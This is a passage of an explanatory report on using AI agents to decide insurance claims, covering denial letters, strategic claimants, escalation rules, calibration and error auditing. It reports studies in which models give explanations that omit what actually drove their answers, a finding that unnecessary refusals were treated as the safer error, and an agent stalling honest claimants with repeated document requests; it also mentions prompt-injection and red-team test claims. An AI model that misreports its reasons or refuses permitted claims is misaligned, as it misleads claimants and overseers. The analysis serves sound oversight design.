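| Federal rules for employer health plans | Yes | Relevant documents, on request | Possibly, through those documents |

A duty to list every ground has a drawback when an agent writes the denial letter. Some American courts stop insurers from defending a denial on a ground the letter left out, so an insurer has good reason to include anything that might apply. An agent can find twelve arguable exclusions as easily as one. The homeowner would then have to answer all twelve, even if the insurer seriously believed that only the one about heating applied.

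### Why the written reason may not be the real one

A claims agent can write a courteous, specific letter that cites the correct clause, but nothing in the way a language model works guarantees that the stated reason led to the refusal. The agent might have refused the claim because of a fraud score, then written about the thermostat because letters refusing such claims usually mention it.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation gives the real reasons for its answer by changing the input and seeing how the answer changes. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

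In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on models that write out their reasoning. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average, so a detailed denial letter may still omit something that affected the decision.

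Other tests alter the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it. The answer usually changed on some tasks, which suggests that the model was using the reasoning, but it rarely changed on others.

All these models are old by the standards of December 2026, and none was deciding a claim. The newer models in InsClaimBench did not have to explain their decisions, but they often refused claims correctly while misjudging a condition. Letters based on those judgments would give claimants incorrect reasons for the refusal.

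An insurer can run its own version of the test. Suppose it takes 200 denials, reverses the facts each letter cites, and runs the claims again. The agent approves 170 but still denies 30. Staff find that 18 of the 30 have another valid ground for denial that the letter omitted, such as a lapsed policy. The other 12 have no such ground, so something the letter did not mention caused those denials. The insurer should also rerun the unchanged claims, because an inconsistent agent will reverse some decisions by chance.

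A claimant may not be owed money even if the account of the agent's reasoning is false. If the heating was off without a good excuse, the exclusion applies regardless of why the agent denied the claim. The letter should therefore base the denial on a policy term and evidence that someone has checked, rather than on the agent's description of its own reasoning. The agent's actual reasons still matter because the pattern of denials can be unfair even when each letter cites a valid ground. For example, the agent might enforce a receipt rule against people from one district and overlook it for others.

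### What people do with a rule once they know it

Telling CK how different data would have changed her result helps her contest it, but the same kind of explanation also helps dishonest claimants. If an insurer explains that it refused a claim because the invoice was dated two days before the policy began, the next forger who hears about it will choose a later date, although the insurer will still have the original invoice on file.

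Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues gave this problem its standard form in *Strategic Classification* (2016). A decision-maker announces a rule, and people change whatever the rule measures if they gain more from approval than they lose by making the change. One of their examples is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. A school that admitted pupils on that basis would mainly encourage parents to buy books. The decision-maker should therefore choose a rule that will be accurate after people adapt to it.

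Suppose an insurer scores the paperwork for $500 claims from 0 to 100, and before anyone adapts, honest claims score above 60 and false ones below. If improving the paperwork costs $25 a point, a liar will raise the score by at most 20 points to collect $500, so the insurer can reject false claims by setting the threshold at 80. But an honest claimant who starts at 65 must then spend $375 on better paperwork to collect $500. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli et al., 2019) examines this burden on people who deserve approval. If a language model cuts the cost to $5 a point, a liar can afford to raise the score by 100 points, so no threshold will work.

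In Hardt and colleagues' model, adapting changes how people appear to the decision-maker but not whether they deserve approval. Real rules can also change behaviour for the better, a possibility Kleinberg and Raghavan study in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019). If an insurer announces that it will check thermostat logs after a frozen pipe, some homeowners will leave the heating on and fewer pipes will burst. Announcing that it distrusts vague descriptions will lead people to write better descriptions of the same losses, including invented ones.

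Keeping the rule secret also has drawbacks. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme and colleagues, 2021) considers people who must guess a hidden rule from what happened to others. Some guess wrong, and the decision-maker can then make worse decisions than if it had published the rule. An honest claimant who doesn't know what counts as proof may throw it away.

### Claims just below the receipt limit

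Suppose an insurer announces that it needs no receipt for a stolen item worth up to $200. It receives 2,000 claims a year for single items, with real values spread evenly from $0 to $400, so about 100 fall between $180 and $200. After the announcement, one in five of the 400 people whose items were worth $100 to $180 claims $195 instead. These 80 people gain an average of $55 each, or $4,400 in total.

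People who lost more than the limit may also claim just below it. Suppose 100 people with items worth over $200 have no receipt and ask for $195 each rather than argue. Their items were worth $300 on average, so together they give up $10,500. The insurer now sees 280 claims just below the limit instead of 100, and only 80 of them, or 29 percent, are padded.

An agent that learned to treat $195 as a sign of fraud would be wrong about most of these people. Auditing them all would also lose money. With the earlier audit, which costs $20 and detects four in five lies, the insurer would spend $5,600 to save $3,520.

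Keeping the limit secret would reduce padding, but people without receipts might not claim at all. The insurer could instead announce what else it accepts above $200, such as a card statement or an old photograph of the item. Some of the 100 could then claim their full loss, and other customers might start to photograph their belongings, which would be a real improvement. A few random checks below the limit would discourage padding without singling out anyone who claims $195.

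### A denial the claimant can answer

An insurer can avoid much of the conflict between explanation and fraud control if it uses fraud indicators only to choose which claims to check, and refuses a claim only because of what the check finds. It can then tell the claimant the finding and keep the indicators private. In the earlier example, audits of the 670 flagged photographs would expose 144 fakes, so about one flag in five would lead to a refusal. If the insurer refused all 670, the flag would determine the outcome, as SCHUFA's score did, and the insurer would have to explain the flag.

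Fraud indicators could well be trade secrets, since much of their value comes from claimants not knowing them. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, an insurer that owed an explanation could not decide on its own to withhold them and would have to show them to the data protection authority or a court.

Suppose an agent notices that an invoice for a stolen camera has the same layout as invoices in several other claims, and recommends checking the claim. The letter could read as follows.

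> We are paying $410 for your suitcase and clothes, but not the $640 you claimed for a camera. Section 4 of your policy requires proof that you owned any item worth more than $200. You sent invoice 2217, dated March 3. On November 12 we called the shop on a number we found in the business register, and the manager could not find that invoice or any sale of this model on that date. We have no other proof that you owned the camera. An AI system read your documents and recommended a further check. Dana Ruiz, a claims handler, called the shop, read your file and made this decision. We have not concluded that you were dishonest. We will look again if the shop corrects its records, or if you send a card statement showing the purchase or the warranty card with the serial number. You can ask for our note of the call and the documents we used. You have until January 15 to appeal in writing or by phone,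 and someone who has not worked on your claim will decide the appeal. You can also complain to the state insurance department, whose details are below.

The letter gives the claimant a specific finding and several ways to dispute it, without mentioning the layout of the invoice. It does reveal that the insurer calls shops. A forger could then set up a fake business with a working phone, but that takes far more effort than changing a template.

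Even with the letter, a claimant who paid cash at a shop with poor records may be unable to prove an honest purchase. The letter also leaves out why the agent picked this claim, so the claimant can't tell whether the agent picks people like them too often, though a regulator could find out by comparing many files. The statement about dishonesty is fair only if the insurer acts consistently with it. If the insurer also reports the claim to an industry fraud database, the claimant may first learn of the suspicion when another insurer refuses to cover them.

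## When the agent should hand a claim to a person

The letter about the stolen camera was possible because a claims handler had time to call a shop. An insurer can't give every claim that much attention, so it needs a rule for escalation, which means passing a claim from the agent to a person to decide. An insurer might receive 100,000 claims a year and spend $40 on each human review. About $20 of that pays for 20 minutes of a reviewer's time, and the rest covers supervision, phone calls and the cost of making an honest claimant wait. All figures for this insurer are illustrative.

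### A rule for paying without review

If the agent pays a claim of *A* dollars, and there is a chance *e* that the insurer does not owe the money, the expected loss is *eA*. Paying at once is cheaper than reviewing the claim first when

*eA* < 40, or *e* < 40/*A*.

The agent can therefore pay a $500 claim without review if the chance of error is below 8 percent. The chance has to be below 0.4 percent for a $10,000 claim and below about 0.3 percent for the $13,000 payment on the burst pipe.

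DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a general version of this rule. An agent should escalate when its chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. They also prove that consistently overestimating or underestimating that chance raises costs.

If a claim is padded, the insurer loses only the padded part. A 30 percent chance that $100 of a $500 claim is padding costs $30 on average, so the insurer should pay without a review. The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, each review saves half as much, and the acceptable chance of error on a $500 claim doubles to 16 percent, though it is usually better to improve the reviews than to accept more errors.

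### Estimating the chance of error

On *InsClaimBench*, the best models got about one payout decision in five wrong. If one payment in five were wrong, the expected loss on a $500 claim would be $100, and the insurer could skip review only on claims below $200. To skip review on larger claims, it has to identify the ones the agent has probably decided correctly. That requires calibrated error estimates, meaning that about 2 percent of the decisions given a 2 percent chance of error should turn out to be wrong.

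Language models often misjudge their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films, then choose whether to act on each prediction or escalate. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80 percent and an actual accuracy of 78 percent. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of comments. An insurer that compared only the averages would miss these errors.

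ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, simply asked 15 models how sure they were of their answers to 200 multiple-choice questions. Five did worse than a guesser who always gave a 25 percent chance of being right. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was practically tied for the best calibration, so accuracy and calibration can go together. Within each generation, though, the smaller models were worse calibrated, and those are the ones an insurer with $14 to spend on a claim might choose. All these models are older than the best ones available in December 2026.

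When a model declines to answer, that is still some evidence that its answer would have been wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that models declined more often when their earlier answer had been wrong, in every combination of model and dataset it tested.

An insurer could put the payment rule in the agent's instructions and let the agent apply it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this approach on small open models by telling them to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention at a 75 percent threshold from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the wording and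 not to the threshold. An insurer whose agent escalated more claims after a change of instructions could easily mistake the increase for compliance with the payment rule.

Larger models can do better. GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice 65 percent of the time by default, and 87 percent when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave it the relative costs and allowed longer reasoning. They also trained a small model to do the cost calculation, and it was almost always right when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model generated its own, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84 percent. Ordinary software can do the calculation, but the accuracy estimate is harder to get and has to come from claims that people have checked.

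The insurer could take several thousand past claims, have careful reviewers establish the right answers, and measure how often the agent is wrong for each type of claim and level of stated confidence. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second model to make such estimates for content moderation, using signals that include the first model's stated confidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets the cut-off for accepting answers so that even a cautious estimate of the error rate among them stays below a chosen limit. That limit applies to all accepted answers together, so the error rate could average 2 percent overall but be 10 percent on large claims.

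Such estimates also go out of date. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that its calibration gives no comparable guarantee when the dataset changes. When Moon calibrated a cut-off on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the cut-off did worse at the 75 percent threshold than the plain "I abstain" instruction. A storm, a new policy wording or a new kind of fake invoice could make an insurer's estimates wrong in the same way.

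Showing that an error rate is very low also takes a lot of evidence. If reviewers check 750 claims of around $10,000 and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.4 percent, the most the rule allows. An insurer that has checked fewer than 750 such claims should send every claim of this size to a person.

### Using a second model as a critic

In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) tested whether a second model could catch the first one's mistakes in underwriting, the decision whether to insure someone and on what terms. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted a recommendation, a second copy criticised it as a sceptical reviewer, and the first revised it once. A human underwriter always made the final decision. Roy and Singh used 500 cases with answers agreed by experts, plus some smaller stress tests.

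| Result | Agent alone | Agent and critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 92% | 96% |
| Correct decisions on the 150 complex cases | 85% | 93% |
| Cases with invented statements | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risky applications wrongly accepted | 18 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| Contradictory files noticed | 13 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Unfamiliar types of business left to a person | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Cost of running the models | $0.29 | $0.55 |

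Under the payment rule, spending 26 cents to cut the chance of error from 8 to 4 percent doubles the largest claim the agent can pay without review, from $500 to $1,000. The critic caught 87 percent of problems, and about one in eight of its flags was a false alarm. Roy and Singh did not test whether a second look without a critic would have worked as well.

The underwriting researchers call their results an upper bound because the cases were curated and real files are messier. The gains also may not carry over to claims. An underwriter who is unsure can attach a condition, such as new wiring within a year, but a claims agent has to establish what happened and what the insurer owes. A critic that compares the recommendation with the file can detect that a restaurant claiming to serve no alcohol has cocktails on its menu, but not that an invoice is forged if it agrees with everything else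 in the file. All fifteen attempts at prompt injection failed, but so few attempts could easily miss a weakness.

Excessive caution also does more harm in claims than in underwriting. Roy and Singh found unnecessary refusals or restrictions in about 3 percent of cases and considered this the safer kind of mistake, but a refusal that would lose a sale in underwriting is a wrongful denial in claims. A critic that only looks for reasons not to pay would make wrongful denials more common, so an insurer should also have a critic that looks for reasons to pay.

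The critic's verdict can also determine whether a person reviews a claim. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a second model, the critic, looks for weaknesses in the first model's answer and then accepts, challenges or rejects it. A claims agent could pay small claims that the critic accepts and send the others to a person, who would settle any disagreement between the models.

### Claimants who learn the limit

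Suppose an insurer measures a 4 percent error rate and lets its agent pay claims of up to $1,000. A strategic policyholder who discovers the limit can claim $950, or divide $3,000 of invented losses into four claims of $750. The 4 percent figure came from people who did not know about the limit, so it no longer holds for claims just below $1,000. If 15 percent of $950 claims are false, the insurer loses an average of about $142 on each one the agent pays.

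To catch divided claims, the insurer applies the $1,000 limit to the total the agent has paid without review over the past year to the same policyholder, address or bank account. The second $750 claim then goes to a person. If an honest family has a bad year, a person reviews their claim instead of the agent refusing it. Repair firms need a different test because a busy garage appears in hundreds of genuine claims. The insurer can instead look for an unusual rise in a firm's share of claims.

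Claimants with several identities can still get around a running total, so the insurer also needs random checks. Suppose 74,000 claims a year pass the payment rule and the insurer checks 4,000 of them, or 5.4 percent. With the earlier $2,000 penalty and audits that expose a false claim four times in five, someone filing a false $500 claim would still gain $392 on average. The insurer can use checks at this rate to measure fraud, but they would do little to deter it.

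To deter a false $900 claim, the insurer would have to check 39 percent of claims of that size. It could check claims just below the limit at that rate. If 3,000 claims fall between $800 and $1,000, checking 39 percent of them would use about 1,200 of the 4,000 checks. Dishonest claimants might move to smaller amounts, but they would gain less from each claim and have to file more of them, which makes the running total more useful. The checks have to include evidence from outside the file, such as a call to the shop.

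### Denials, low offers and delays

The payment rule would work very badly for denials if the insurer counted only its own losses. Suppose one denial in five is wrong and one wrongly denied claimant in ten contests the decision and wins. A wrongful denial then costs the insurer a tenth of the claim on average, and the rule would leave every denied claim of up to $2,000 unreviewed. The claimants who gave up would bear the rest of the cost.

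A person should therefore decide whenever the agent proposes to refuse a claim, reduce it or treat it as suspected fraud. The rule has to cover reductions because checks on rejections alone, like those at Allianz and Suncorp, might miss them. Deductions that come straight from the policy record, such as the $1,000 deductible on the burst pipe, can go through without review, but the $4,000 deduction for age and wear goes to a person because it requires judgment. If the disputed amount is below $40, the insurer should pay it and add it to the running total.

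Delay can also work as a denial. Suppose an agent keeps asking for documents, and each request leads a fifth of the remaining honest claimants to give up. After four requests, 59 percent of them have given up, and the insurer's records show no denials. The insurer can prevent this by sending the claim to a person at the third request, or after 30 days without a decision, and by not restarting the 30-day count when a document arrives. The same person should then keep the claim until it is settled.

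California already requires insurers to begin any necessary investigation within 15 days of learning of a claim, accept or deny it within 40 days of receiving proof, and explain in writing every 30 days why they need longer. The California Department of Insurance (2026) has accused State Farm, the state's largest home insurer, of missing all three deadlines on some claims from the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. Examiners found 398 violations in 114 of 220 sampled claims, including delays and underpayments, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California cracks down on State Farm after probe finds systemic wildfire claims* (2026). Although the dispute is not about AI, an agent could miss the same deadlines on far more claims.

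State Farm denies any general practice of mishandling or intentionally underpaying claims and describes the problems as "primarily administrative and procedural errors" (San Mateo Daily Journal, *California says State Farm violated the law in handling of insurance claims*). Los Angeles County sued the company in August 2026 over alleged delays, denials and underpayments, which State Farm also disputes. *State Farm Sued by LA County for Delays, Denials to Fire Victims* (Gittelsohn, 2026) reports the company's statement that, nearly 20 months after the fires, it had closed about 78 percent of claims. Some of the remaining claims may be waiting for houses to be rebuilt, so the figure alone does not prove unreasonable delay.

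The penalties are small for a company of State Farm's size. The California Department of Insurance counts another 34 violations from complaints, and the law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful one. All 432 would cost at most $4.3 million, less than 0.1 percent of the $5.7 billion that State Farm said it had paid on fire claims. *California Insurance Law Holds Insurers Accountable for Exam Violations* (Alin, 2026) reports that from January 2027, insurers that don't correct what examiners find will also risk fines of up to $20,000 for each violation. *California seeks up to $4 million from State Farm* (InsuranceNewsNet, 2026) describes another bill, which addressed delays caused by repeatedly reassigning claims to new adjusters.

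### Six reviewers and a storm

With all these rules, the 100,000 claims might divide as follows.

| What happens to the claim | Claims a year | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes payment, and the claim passes the payment rule | 70,000 | Software |
| The same, but the insurer draws the claim for a random check | 4,000 | A person |
| Payment carries too much risk or exceeds the running total | 5,000 | A person |
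| The agent proposes a refusal or reduction, or suspects fraud | 20,000 | A person |
| The claim has been open too long or has had too many document requests | 1,000 | A person |

People decide 30 percent of the 100,000 claims filed. At 20 minutes each, these 30,000 reviews take 10,000 hours. A full-time reviewer has about 1,700 hours a year for reviews after holidays, training and sick leave, so the insurer needs about six reviewers. The reviews cost $1.2 million, or $12 per claim filed.

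The six reviewers can handle 2,550 claims a month, and the agent escalates 2,500 in an ordinary month. If a storm tripled the number of claims for one month, the agent would escalate 7,500, and 4,950 would still be waiting at the end of the month. Once volume returned to normal, the reviewers would have time for only 50 extra claims a month, so clearing the backlog would take more than eight years. Until then, a new claim would wait up to two months for review.

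One extra permanent reviewer would clear the backlog in about ten months, and twelve temporary ones could do it in one month. But every insurer in the area wants temporary staff after the same storm, and new reviewers make mistakes. The insurer could train staff from other departments before a storm and test them on old claims.

Raising the payment limit would not clear the backlog, because most escalated claims are proposed refusals and reductions. Even if the insurer dropped the limit entirely for the storm month, it would remove only 1,250 reviews and still have a backlog of 3,700. Cancelling the random checks would remove another 1,000, but at a time when the large number of real claims makes false ones easiest to hide.

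*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out when a system should send cases to experts who have a queue. It counts the delay to later cases as part of the cost of each referral, so the threshold for referring a case depends on the length of the queue. This is sensible for payments. If the backlog raises the full cost of a review from $40 to $100, the acceptable chance of error on a $500 claim rises from 8 to 20 percent. But a full queue should never let the agent deny a claim. In the paper's model, a full queue forces the system to accept the machine's answer, which would be dangerous for denials because claims would be refused without review.

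Provisional payment reduces the harm from waiting, though it doesn't shorten the queue. If a homeowner claims $900 and the agent disputes $150, the insurer can pay $750 today and leave the $150 for a reviewer. Provisional payment is riskier when the whole claim is in dispute. If the insurer advances $1,500 each to 1,000 such households and 40 percent turn out to be owed nothing, it could lose $600,000. The insurer might limit these advances to people who can't live in their homes. The best plan is probably to pay undisputed amounts at once and bring in trained temporary staff to review the rest.

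### Measuring the errors

When an agent pays a claim without review, the insurer doesn't find out whether the payment was right. Saketos and colleagues show that if a system that learns from its experts becomes too confident about a type of case, it stops referring those cases and never receives the corrections that would change its estimate. The 4,000 random checks solve this problem for payments.

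The insurer should sample denials separately. Suppose reviewers confirm 18,000 refusals and reductions a year. The insurer draws 400 of them at random and gives them to experienced handlers who see neither the agent's proposal nor the first reviewer's decision. If the handlers find that 24 were wrong, the estimated error rate is 6 percent, with a plausible range of about 4 to 8 percent, which suggests roughly 1,080 wrong decisions a year.

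Two careful people may disagree about the same file, so a third should settle the differences. On *InsClaimBench*, pairs of experts working independently agreed on about 91 percent of individual judgments. Rereading a file also won't turn up evidence the claimant never had a chance to send, so the handler should call the claimant in some of the sampled cases.

Now suppose that 540 of the 18,000 claimants appeal and 270 win. The overturn rate is 50 percent, over eight times the estimated error rate, yet the appeals corrected only a quarter of the wrongful denials. Appeals still help find particular mistakes, such as a misread clause that recurs in many letters.

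To test for problems that sampling misses, staff or an outside firm could submit 100 invented claims with forged invoices, losses split across several claims, or text addressed to the agent, and see how many it pays. They should also submit honest but awkward claims, such as one from a homeowner who calls a burst pipe a "leak" and has lost the receipts. Otherwise, an agent could pass the test by refusing everything unusual. The insurer has to keep the invented claims out of its fraud statistics and industry databases.

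To trace an error, the insurer needs a log of what the agent read, its estimated chance of error, the model version, the rule that routed the claim, and what the reviewer changed. The log should also include document requests and the date of every step, because final decisions alone would not show people giving up on their claims.

Finally, someone whose pay does not depend on savings or speed needs the authority to stop the agent. The insurer can set the triggers in advance, such as a wrongful denial rate above 8 percent in the monthly sample. Managers would hesitate to switch the agent off completely, because that would send all 8,300 monthly claims to six people who can handle 2,550. A partial stop is easier to use. The insurer could block the agent's proposed denials and document requests, let it keep paying claims under $300, and have people handle the rest until they find the fault.
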